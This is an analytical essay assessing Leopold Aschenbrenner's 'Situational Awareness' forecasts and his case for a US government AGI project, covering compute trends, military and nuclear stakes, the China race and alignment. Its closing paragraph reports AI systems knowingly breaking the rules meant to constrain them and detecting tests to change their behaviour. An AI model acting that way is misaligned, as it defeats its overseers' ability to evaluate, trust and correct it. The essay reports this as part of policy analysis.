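# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and the Case for a US Government AGI Project

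## The essay series, its author and the forecast behind it

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a series of essays about artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published on 4 June 2024. In its 165 pages he predicts that AI systems much smarter than humans will probably exist by the end of the decade, and that they will determine which states hold military power. He argues that the United States therefore has to build them before China does, and that only a government can run the effort. According to Fortune (2025), he meant the series as the AI era's version of the "Long Telegram", the 1946 dispatch in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to warn Washington about the Soviet threat.

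Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University at nineteen and worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose task was to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, as told in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety research document, which OpenAI regarded as leaking sensitive information. The inability of AI companies to keep secrets became one of his main themes. In *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, Aschenbrenner (2024) says he based the essays only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

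The parts, in order, after a short introduction:

- I. *From GPT-4 to AGI: Counting the OOMs*: the forecast of human-level AI by 2027.
- II. *From AGI to Superintelligence: the Intelligence Explosion*: what happens once AI does AI research.
- IIIa. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*: the money, chips and electricity that the forecast requires.
- IIIb. *Lock Down the Labs*: the theft of AI secrets, above all by China.
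- IIIc. *Superalignment*: the control of systems smarter than their makers.
- IIId. *The Free World Must Prevail*: the military stakes and the race with China.
- IV. *The Project*: the government effort he expects by 2027 or 2028.
- V. *Parting Thoughts*: what follows if he is right.

Several terms from these essays recur throughout the debate. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend; Aschenbrenner calls the problem superalignment when the system is superhuman. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the finished model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for getting more capability from the same computing power, and a thief can use them to train better models.

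### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a tenfold increase. In the first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he follows two trends. The computing power that developers use to train leading models had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year, or roughly 3.2-fold, for a decade and a half. Better algorithms added about another 0.5 OOM a year. In image recognition, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by about 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021, and the research group Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars.

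More computing power and more efficient use of it multiply each other, so their OOMs add. Aschenbrenner calls the product "effective compute". Over four years the trend gives

(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 OOMs, or 10^4 = a 10,000-fold increase.

His own best guess for the four years to the end of 2027 is higher, at about 5 OOMs (100,000-fold), within a range of 3 to 6. The range is the sum of his estimates for physical compute and algorithms. He thinks 2 OOMs of extra physical compute are very likely, and 3 are plausible if someone builds a computing cluster costing more than $100 billion. He expects algorithms to add between 1 and 3 OOMs, most likely 2. The middle of the trend is 4 OOMs, so reaching 5 would take either that cluster or unusually large gains from algorithms.

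That extra OOM matters to Aschenbrenner's headline claim that the world should expect another jump as big as the one from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to GPT-4 in 2023. He puts that earlier jump at 4.5 to 6 OOMs, and the trend alone falls just short of the bottom of that range. So the claim needs a bit more than the "straight lines on a graph" he says it rests on.

Part of his answer is what he calls "unhobbling", changes that release ability a model already has, on top of the growth in effective compute. He estimated that letting a model reason step by step before answering helped on mathematics problems as much as increasing compute more than tenfold. On a benchmark of real software repairs, GPT-4 solved about 2% of tasks by itself and 14 to 23% inside a program that let it plan and use tools. He expected the biggest gain to come from models working usefully for longer. GPT-4 could think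 coherently for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he equates to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would equal months. Researchers had found that in the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more compute during play could replace 1 OOM more in training. If language models behaved similarly, going from minutes to months would be equivalent to about 3 OOMs more training compute.

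The forecast is weaker where it translates effective compute into abilities. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, then makes an expert researcher the next step. Effective compute can be estimated, but the school comparison is an analogy that he himself calls "highly imperfect", and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that 5 more orders of magnitude would produce a researcher's particular skills. He also admits that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that there was "a very real chance things stall out".

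### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and by extension nearly any job that people do remotely. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expects superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, to follow through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and capabilities rise rapidly as a result.

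At 0.5 OOM a year, a decade of algorithmic progress comes to 5 OOMs, or a 100,000-fold gain. Aschenbrenner thinks hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI, working on algorithms around the clock, could make that much progress in a year or less. This would come on top of the 100,000-fold gain that produced AGI. With AGI at the end of 2027, superintelligence would follow around the end of 2028, a year or so earlier than his forecast of "by the end of the decade."

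The main question is whether research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. AI researchers learn by running experiments, which need chips, and adding a million researchers doesn't add any chips. Aschenbrenner has since conceded much of this. The Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026) reports in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* that, in a letter to his hedge fund's investors dated 24 November 2026, he accepts that AI researchers might write 50 times as much code while running only about twice as many experiments. He still thinks the chip shortage will slow the intelligence explosion without preventing it. But making a decade of progress in a year requires a tenfold speed-up, so if the number of experiments only doubles, each one must become about five times as informative.

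### The argument as a chain

The forecast is the first step of a longer argument:

1. Superintelligence is near, probably arriving before 2030.
2. It is a decisive weapon. Whoever has it first could win as one-sidedly as the American-led coalition did in the 1991 Gulf War.
3. China can compete, by building its own systems or by stealing American weights and algorithmic secrets.
4. The United States needs a lead for the sake of safety as well as victory, since a margin of perhaps two years would leave time to slow down and work on alignment.
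5. Only a government can keep such a system secure and hold command over it.

The first step sets the deadline. If superintelligence were coming in 2050, the other four steps could all be true and there would still be no reason to start a government project in 2027. Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress would leave steps two to five as uncertain as before. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, observes that Aschenbrenner uses the same forecasting method for computing power, great-power competition and alignment. Aschenbrenner has a decade and a half of data and a trend line only for computing power. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a piece also titled *Situational Awareness*, writes that Aschenbrenner worries about losing control of superintelligence, but much less than he worries about it obeying an authoritarian regime. This explains why a race can look to him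 like the safer choice.

### The forecast against late 2026

Aschenbrenner has predicted AI capabilities well. In 2024 he predicted that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and that models would soon solve science problems that take PhDs days. The second prediction was too modest. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, found by about 10,000 of its AI agents. *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists the solution among the evidence in Aschenbrenner's letter.

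The best measure of his claim about longer work comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR (November 2026) reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, models would reach a working month, some 160 hours, about nine months later, in the second half of 2027. That would be close to Aschenbrenner's schedule. However, these are largely software tasks with checkable answers, and models fail half their attempts at tasks of this length. A researcher's job also includes choosing which problem to work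 on, and METR finds progress harder to score on tasks without a clear right answer.

Aschenbrenner's account of the causes of AI progress has held up less well than his dates. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Aschenbrenner's figures for GPT-4 run from 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25, so those Claude models used at most about twelve times as much compute, and possibly less than three times as much. His trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year implies an increase of around fiftyfold since GPT-4. Physical compute for these models therefore grew more slowly than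 his trend, and algorithms made up the difference.

This slightly changes the relative importance of the later steps in Aschenbrenner's argument. If most of the advantage lies in methods, algorithmic secrets are more valuable than he assumed, and a rival can steal a method far more easily than a warehouse of chips. But Kaplan adds that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That fits the worry about experiments, since finding better algorithms may depend on having enough chips to test ideas.

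There are also early signs of the feedback loop. According to 晓静, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that by October 2026 capabilities there were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with about 80% of the speed-up due to AI assistance. This is still far below the tenfold acceleration that the intelligence explosion would require.

### The 2026 letter and the hedge fund

Aschenbrenner has not postponed his forecast dates. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), his 167-page letter of November 2026 predicts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% of it by November 2027. The timetable then puts superhuman automated AI researchers at the end of 2027 and full superintelligence in 2028. His fund's internal model estimates that 2027 will bring two to six years of progress at the 2024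 pace, with a median of about three.

Aschenbrenner calls the automation curve a hypothesis and "not a fit". In 2024 he could cite fifteen years of data on computing power. Now he is projecting the step that matters most, from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them, before he has data to fit a curve to. The June 2027 date at least makes the forecast easy to check.

Critics have long objected that he profits when people believe him. Lawfare noted in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, and Fortune (2025) reported that several former OpenAI colleagues considered him a lucky novice who was "repackaging hype into a hedge fund pitch". Goldman (2026) reported that the fund, also called Situational Awareness, has bet on suppliers of the AI boom, including power companies and Bitcoin miners. Its largest private holding is Anthropic,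 whose products supply much of the evidence in the letter.

This conflict of interest is a good reason to check his numbers against other people's. METR's time horizons provide such a check, but the figures on how much work Anthropic's staff hand to AI agents come from Anthropic, which has its own interest. The conflict also matters more for some steps of the argument than for others. An owner of Anthropic shares gains when investors expect superintelligence soon, but it is much less obvious that he gains if the government takes over Anthropic's most valuable work.

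The fund's results are poor evidence for or against the forecast. It lost 67% in July 2026 and sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel, at more than 10% below market value according to Fortune (2026). Aschenbrenner had borrowed heavily, and his hedges failed when software shares he had bet against rose. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. A bad month for memory-chip shares is hardly evidence about whether AI can automate research, and the earlier gains mostly showed that companies were buying chips and electricity.

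The events of July are relevant to how much to risk on a predicted date. According to 虎嗅网, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran blamed the effect of conviction on how the fund managed its positions, rather than the bet on AI. Governments can make the same mistake. A government that reorganised its whole AI industry around 2028 could be right about where the technology is going and still suffer badly if the technology arrived in 2034.

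The letter appears to add nothing to what Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about China and a government project. 虎嗅网 gives a source for each of fifty claims he makes, and the entries on The Project, laboratory security and the free world's need to win all cite the 2024 essays. The commentary also points out that he treats a government project as inevitable but leaves it out of his investment timetable. The omission is strange because he holds a large stake in Anthropic and expected the state to step in by 2027 or 2028, though it may only mean that investors hadn't asked. His reasons for thinking that superintelligence would decide a war are still the ones he gave in 2024.

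## Whether superintelligence would be a decisive weapon

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the part of Situational Awareness that deals with war, Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the best human, inventing weapons day and night. He thinks they would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. That would be like a twentieth-century army going from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that, and then to stealth and precision weapons. Once AI had also solved robotics, robot factories would multiply, and the leading country could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

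New weapon designs would arrive faster than new factories to build them. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy grows about 1.7-fold in two years and nearly fourteenfold in ten. Two years into the boom, the leader would have many new designs but not much more industry to build them with, unless it switched a large share of its factories to weapons.

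### How long the lead would have to be

A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold speed-up. If a rival starts the same acceleration later, the gap in military technology is

10 × the lead in years.

A two-year lead is therefore equivalent to 20 years of technological progress, and a three-year lead to 30. These figures match the 20-to-30-year lead that Aschenbrenner thinks the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He writes that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as that war, but a one-year lead is equivalent to only ten years of progress, and a three-month lead to 2.5.

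Yet Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He relies on a jump in AI capability rather than on three months producing 20 years' worth of technology, which would require research to run 80 times as fast as normal. During a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superhuman systems might then be decisive by themselves, through hacking that shuts down the enemy's forces, drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or new bioweapons.

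*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, describes two extremes. If capabilities improve gradually as resources grow, the country that is behind can safely wait. If they improve abruptly, a small lead may be decisive. So far progress has been fast but fairly steady. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lead amounts to less than one doubling in the length of task a model can complete, while a two-year lead amounts to between six and seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase. These figures describe software work before any intelligence explosion, so they don't rule out a jump, but a government that relied on a three-month lead would be assuming that one will happen.

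### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years is enough to decide a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. He points out that none of this was "godlike", and he expects that superintelligence could also win without godlike technology.

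The military analyst Stephen Biddle offers a different explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He puts coalition deaths at 240 and finds that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre, whereas Aschenbrenner says it barely matched them. Six weeks of bombing had also destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks before the ground war began. Still, some 2,000 tanks survived, and the elite Republican Guard fought back. Historically, a defending force of that size would have killed far more attackers.

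Better equipment doesn't explain this by itself. Two divisions of US Marines attacked mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its modern M1A1s. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, M1A1 units nearly always lose to a skilled opposing force with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tank that the Guard used. Biddle argues that the new weapons did so well because the Iraqis kept making mistakes that left them exposed. The Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions in a flat desert and stopped no shells. Its forward posts gave no warning, so some crews were probably in air raid shelters when the American tanks opened fire.

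Biddle tested the idea with computer simulations of one engagement, the Battle of 73 Easting, changing one or two conditions at a time.

| Simulated battle | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As fought | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive warning but don't dig in | about 2 |
| Both Iraqi errors, US without thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
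| Both Iraqi errors, US formation strung out | more than 25 |

With both errors corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, even with the same superior technology. This weakens the claim that a 20-year gap produces a victory with few losses. But correcting only one error barely helped the Iraqis, and Biddle concludes that the better the attacker's weapons, the less room a defender has for mistakes. Superintelligence might also supply the skill. Pruet and colleagues describe an AI planner that looks further ahead than its opponent's and sets traps the opponent can't see. If AI widened the gap in skill as well as in weapons, Biddle's conclusion would support Aschenbrenner's comparison better than Aschenbrenner's own argument does.

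Daryl Press disputed Biddle's account, arguing that either technology or skill would have been enough on its own. Biddle (1997) replied in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that Press was explaining why the war was one-sided, whereas Biddle had asked why the coalition's losses were lower than those of even the most successful attackers in history. Both questions matter to Aschenbrenner's argument. A 20-year gap may well decide who wins, but he also claims that the leader could obliterate a rival's forces "without taking significant casualties". The coalition's low casualties in 1991 depended on Iraq fighting badly, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

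### Disarming a nuclear power

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. While both sides have one, starting a nuclear war is suicidal, and even a much stronger country can push its rival only so far. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let one country eliminate its rival's second-strike capability. Better sensors would locate the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage the rest of the rival's nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

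This is a much bigger claim than the one the Gulf War illustrates. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact "subnuclear dominance", and one that overturns the nuclear balance a "strategic monopoly". A repeat of the Gulf War would be subnuclear dominance.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI would bring a strategic monopoly. They argued this in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (Foreign Affairs, 2025) and discussed each type of weapon in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks radar, so submarine hunters depend mostly on sound, and the ocean is noisy and covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to pick out faint traces. But an attacker would have to find every submarine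 at once, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, and the other side can fill the water with decoys that play recordings of submarines. A country can hide mobile launchers by hanging netting over roads and sending out dummy trucks. Many of these defences are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

Missile defence has a similar problem, because decoys cost less than interceptors. Aschenbrenner cites Israel's interception of "99%" of some 300 Iranian missiles in 2024. Winter-Levy warns against generalising from defending a small country to defending a continent. He says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

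If an attacker destroyed 295 of 300 missiles, most academic theorists think the remaining five would deter almost as well as the full 300, while American policy has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Aschenbrenner's claim that it would be "no contest" holds only if almost no weapons survive. The attacker would have to achieve this without ever rehearsing the strike against the real targets.

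This reassurance is weakest on timing. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Pruet and colleagues consider a case in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. At that rate, 20 years of progress would take two. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first deployment, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected by the end of that submarine's service life. The navy can't respond quickly, either. Work on the first of these submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could create dangerous periods if it advanced faster than states adapted, and that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion.

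*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that the country leading in AI could disarm a nuclear rival. Pimpale argues that high costs have protected deterrence, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make weapons about ten times cheaper without any new physics. The leader could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines by their wakes, fleets of underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his illustration, stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, and missile defence becomes economical once the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold fall. However, the tenfold fall he forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and cheap decoys would give the advantage back to the side launching the missiles.

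Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold fall is also thin. At the two rocket companies he examines, between 31% and 51% of spending goes on production, launch operations and materials. Even if AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale gives reasons to expect savings there, but no estimate that adds up to a tenfold fall.

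The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed a chapter to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his view but suggests that people guessing at the limits of superintelligence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair reason to be unsure, but not to think, as Aschenbrenner does, that disarming a nuclear power "seems likely".

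### Whether a state could get and use it in time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". In the LessWrong post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz, a writer working with the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims about it. The theoretical claim is that some possible AI technology would give a superpower such an advantage. The practical claim is that the United States, as things stand, could get that technology soon enough to justify the investment. The case for a race depends on the practical claim, but mouse-sized drones and transparent oceans are arguments for the theoretical one.

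An invention becomes a usable weapon only after testing, production, training and new doctrine. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Aschenbrenner admits that frictions could slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage needs nothing "godlike" and that a billion superintelligent scientists could do a great deal. His argument is reasonable for a conventional war, since ordinary improvements were enough in the 1991 Gulf War and a weapon that works most of the time is still useful. It's much less convincing for a nuclear first strike, which has to work almost perfectly the first time.

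In the 2026 letter, he concedes that AI may only double the number of experiments, which makes the problem worse. Weapons tests are usually slower than AI experiments, because someone has to fly the missile or take the sensor to sea. If military research only doubled in speed, a two-year lead would be worth four years of technology instead of 20. Better simulations would raise the four-year figure, though nobody knows by how much.

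Secrecy is another difficulty. As Winter-Levy points out, a country could hide a sudden improvement in how its AI reads the satellite images and intercepts it already collects, but hardly an ocean full of sensors or a continental missile shield. A rival would therefore get the most warning of the hardware that Aschenbrenner relies on most, and could disperse its weapons, build more of them, or try to sabotage the project.

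Even a country with the advantage might not use it, or might gain little from it. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did but didn't use them to impose its will on Moscow. Mateusz adds that great military superiority didn't give the United States the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. The last example is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, which uses Iraq as its model of decisive victory. He could reply that destroying a rival's army is enough for safety, whoever governs the country afterwards, but that would be less than the "complete dominance" he describes.

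### Cyberattack in 2026

Delays in building and testing matter least in cyberattacks, because copying software doesn't require a factory. Superhuman hacking is also the first weapon Aschenbrenner mentions when he argues that a lead of months could be decisive.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (CyberScoop, November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Breaches also rose in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first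 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to "Double Trouble" (Nippon.com, November 2026).

What criminals do with cheap models is a poor measure of what the best systems can do. In "Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude", Anthropic (July 2026) reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a new attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Experts had missed the attack in two years of review. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, but a government that found a similar attack could keep it secret.

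Defenders have the same tools. "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Winter-Levy regards it as an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

A nuclear command network is much harder to hack than a company's customer database. The American network has more than 150 systems, and an intruder who stayed inside long enough to be useful would risk discovery and retaliation. Even disabling the network might not prevent a response. British submarines carry sealed letters that may order the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Even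 Pimpale, who thinks AI could end nuclear deterrence, considers it unlikely that anyone could fully hack a launch-on-warning system. He expects AI-driven attacks to confuse or delay it. A delay would help only an attacker who already had the other capabilities needed for a first strike.

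## Whether a lead over China would make AI safer

Aschenbrenner's other reason for wanting the United States to stay ahead is safety. He argues that a country in a close race has no time to spare for alignment, while one with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on alignment, and could offer its rival a deal once the outcome was clear. This argument assumes that China can compete, because without a serious rival the United States could slow down whenever it liked.

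### China's chips, power and algorithms

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. He expected that to change once the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) understood what AGI would mean for its power. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

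Chinese factories could already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's version gave two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip, and he didn't think the extra cost would matter much. By his figures, production accounts for less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for at most 60% of the cost of a data centre. If production costs tripled, the increase in the total would be at most

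2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24, or about a quarter.

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the tighter limit on the largest clusters. China might outbuild the United States, since in the previous decade it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

He left open how many of these chips China could make, and production has turned out to be the main constraint. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest data centers. "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

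A site with 7% of the capacity is about fourteen times smaller, a gap of 1.15 orders of magnitude. On Aschenbrenner's trend for physical compute, closing it would take more than two years. But the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and they are only months behind the leading American ones. American labs have stronger models they haven't released, and comparing two sites can't establish the gap between two countries. Still, Aschenbrenner expected that within a few years, unless China stole them, better Western algorithms would be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold larger cluster, on top of any advantage in chips. A gap of months suggests that the algorithmic advantage is smaller than that, whether because of theft, published research or good work by Chinese labs.

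### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner's example of a safety measure is a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If the rival keeps going, the delay comes straight off the lead:

- With a two-year lead, 24 − 6 = 18 months remain.
- With a two-month lead, 2 − 6 = −4, so the country that paused is now four months behind.

The country with a two-month lead therefore won't pause, however worried its scientists are. The same logic applies to his other suggestion, moving a large share of computing power from improving capabilities to alignment research. The subtraction also works only if the rival can't copy the leader's systems. If China stole the weights on the first day of the pause, the original lead would make no difference.

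Aschenbrenner also counts on these months for military advantage. At his tenfold rate of military progress, a six-month pause would cut a two-year lead from 20 years' worth of technology to 15. The United States would need a lead of two and a half years to pause and still keep the full 20.

The United States doesn't have a two-year lead now, though export controls could widen the gap. Rendall and colleagues describe repeated loosening of those controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Dubach counts the looser controls among the ways Washington has departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Chinese labs had also been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A stricter rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing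 power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...".

The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026). If the gap today is six months and the whole Chinese industry slowed to half the American pace as a result, the gap would grow by six months a year and reach two years at the end of 2029. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays predict superintelligence by the end of the decade, which would leave barely enough time to build a two-year lead, but his 2026 letter predicts it in 2028, which would be too soon.

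One advantage of export controls over an American sprint is that they lengthen the lead by slowing China down, without requiring American developers to hurry through the dangerous period.

### The danger of a dictator

Aschenbrenner would want the United States to win even if China were equally careful about safety. He argues that dictatorships have always ended because people rebel, soldiers refuse orders or rivals stage coups, but that a ruler with superintelligence could prevent all of this with a perfectly obedient robot army and police force, and AI that assessed every citizen for disloyalty. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and a free society can correct its mistakes. He admits that he doesn't know the CCP's intentions, but points to the camps for Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and mass surveillance.

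The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Leopold Model*, thinks Aschenbrenner exaggerates the difference between an American and a Chinese victory. He would much prefer an American one, but gives only about a 25% chance that Chinese control would lead to a dystopia and American control wouldn't. He suspects that much of what makes dictatorships terrible comes from scarcity and the ruler's fear of losing power, and that neither would apply to a ruler with superintelligence.

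Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system able to defeat any foreign army would also give the few Americans who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitution would hold, but his own argument about robot armies gives a reason to doubt it, since democracies also rely partly on soldiers who can refuse illegal orders. Still, the United States starts with courts, elections and a free press, so the risk is lower there than in China.

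### Why Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty

An alternative is for both countries to agree not to race, but Aschenbrenner calls this "fanciful". He argues that governments that feared AGI would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. Each would be tempted to start a secret crash programme, which he calls "breakout", and would expect the other to do the same.

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be like the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing to give up all their nuclear weapons. If they had done that, the first to build a few could have threatened the other with destruction. The large cuts they made in the 1980s still left each with thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated by building more would have faced devastating retaliation. He also notes that climate treaties have gone badly, even though climate change looks like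 a much easier problem.

Aschenbrenner would rather negotiate after the race is effectively over. Once Chinese leaders knew they couldn't win, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered help with civilian nuclear power and had American military strength behind it.

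China would also have reason to distrust this deal, because if superintelligence brings complete dominance, China could not hold the United States to its promise. Its leaders would have to decide while they could still act against the American project, which is when Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". Rendall and colleagues add that the plan relies on an American government that wants a safety regime. They see little sign that the Trump administration, which says it is pursuing "global AI dominance", cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

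### Whether more time would solve alignment

In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* (2024), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts much of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He thinks superintelligence is 5 to 15 years away and praises Aschenbrenner for being candid about the danger. But he thinks nobody is close to knowing how to control such a system, so whoever builds it will kill everyone. He compares superintelligence to a doomsday device. On this view, it doesn't matter who builds it first, and a two-year lead helps only if two years is enough to learn how to control it.

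Bensinger wants the United States to lead an international alliance that prohibits AI smarter than humans. For governments that aren't yet convinced, he proposes confining frontier development to a few monitored computing clusters, with the same rules for every country that signs. Those governments could then shut down frontier development if they decided to.

He answers the breakout argument by saying that a government won't cheat to get a machine it expects will destroy it. That works only if both governments share his view of the risk. One reader of the post replied that staking everything on a global ban looks like the bigger gamble if the chance of disaster is 5%, while Aschenbrenner's plan looks like the bigger gamble if the chance is 90%.

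Evidence from 2026 shows that developers haven't solved the problem. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of AI systems that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them, and note that leading models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour. None of this shows that two more years of work would be useless.

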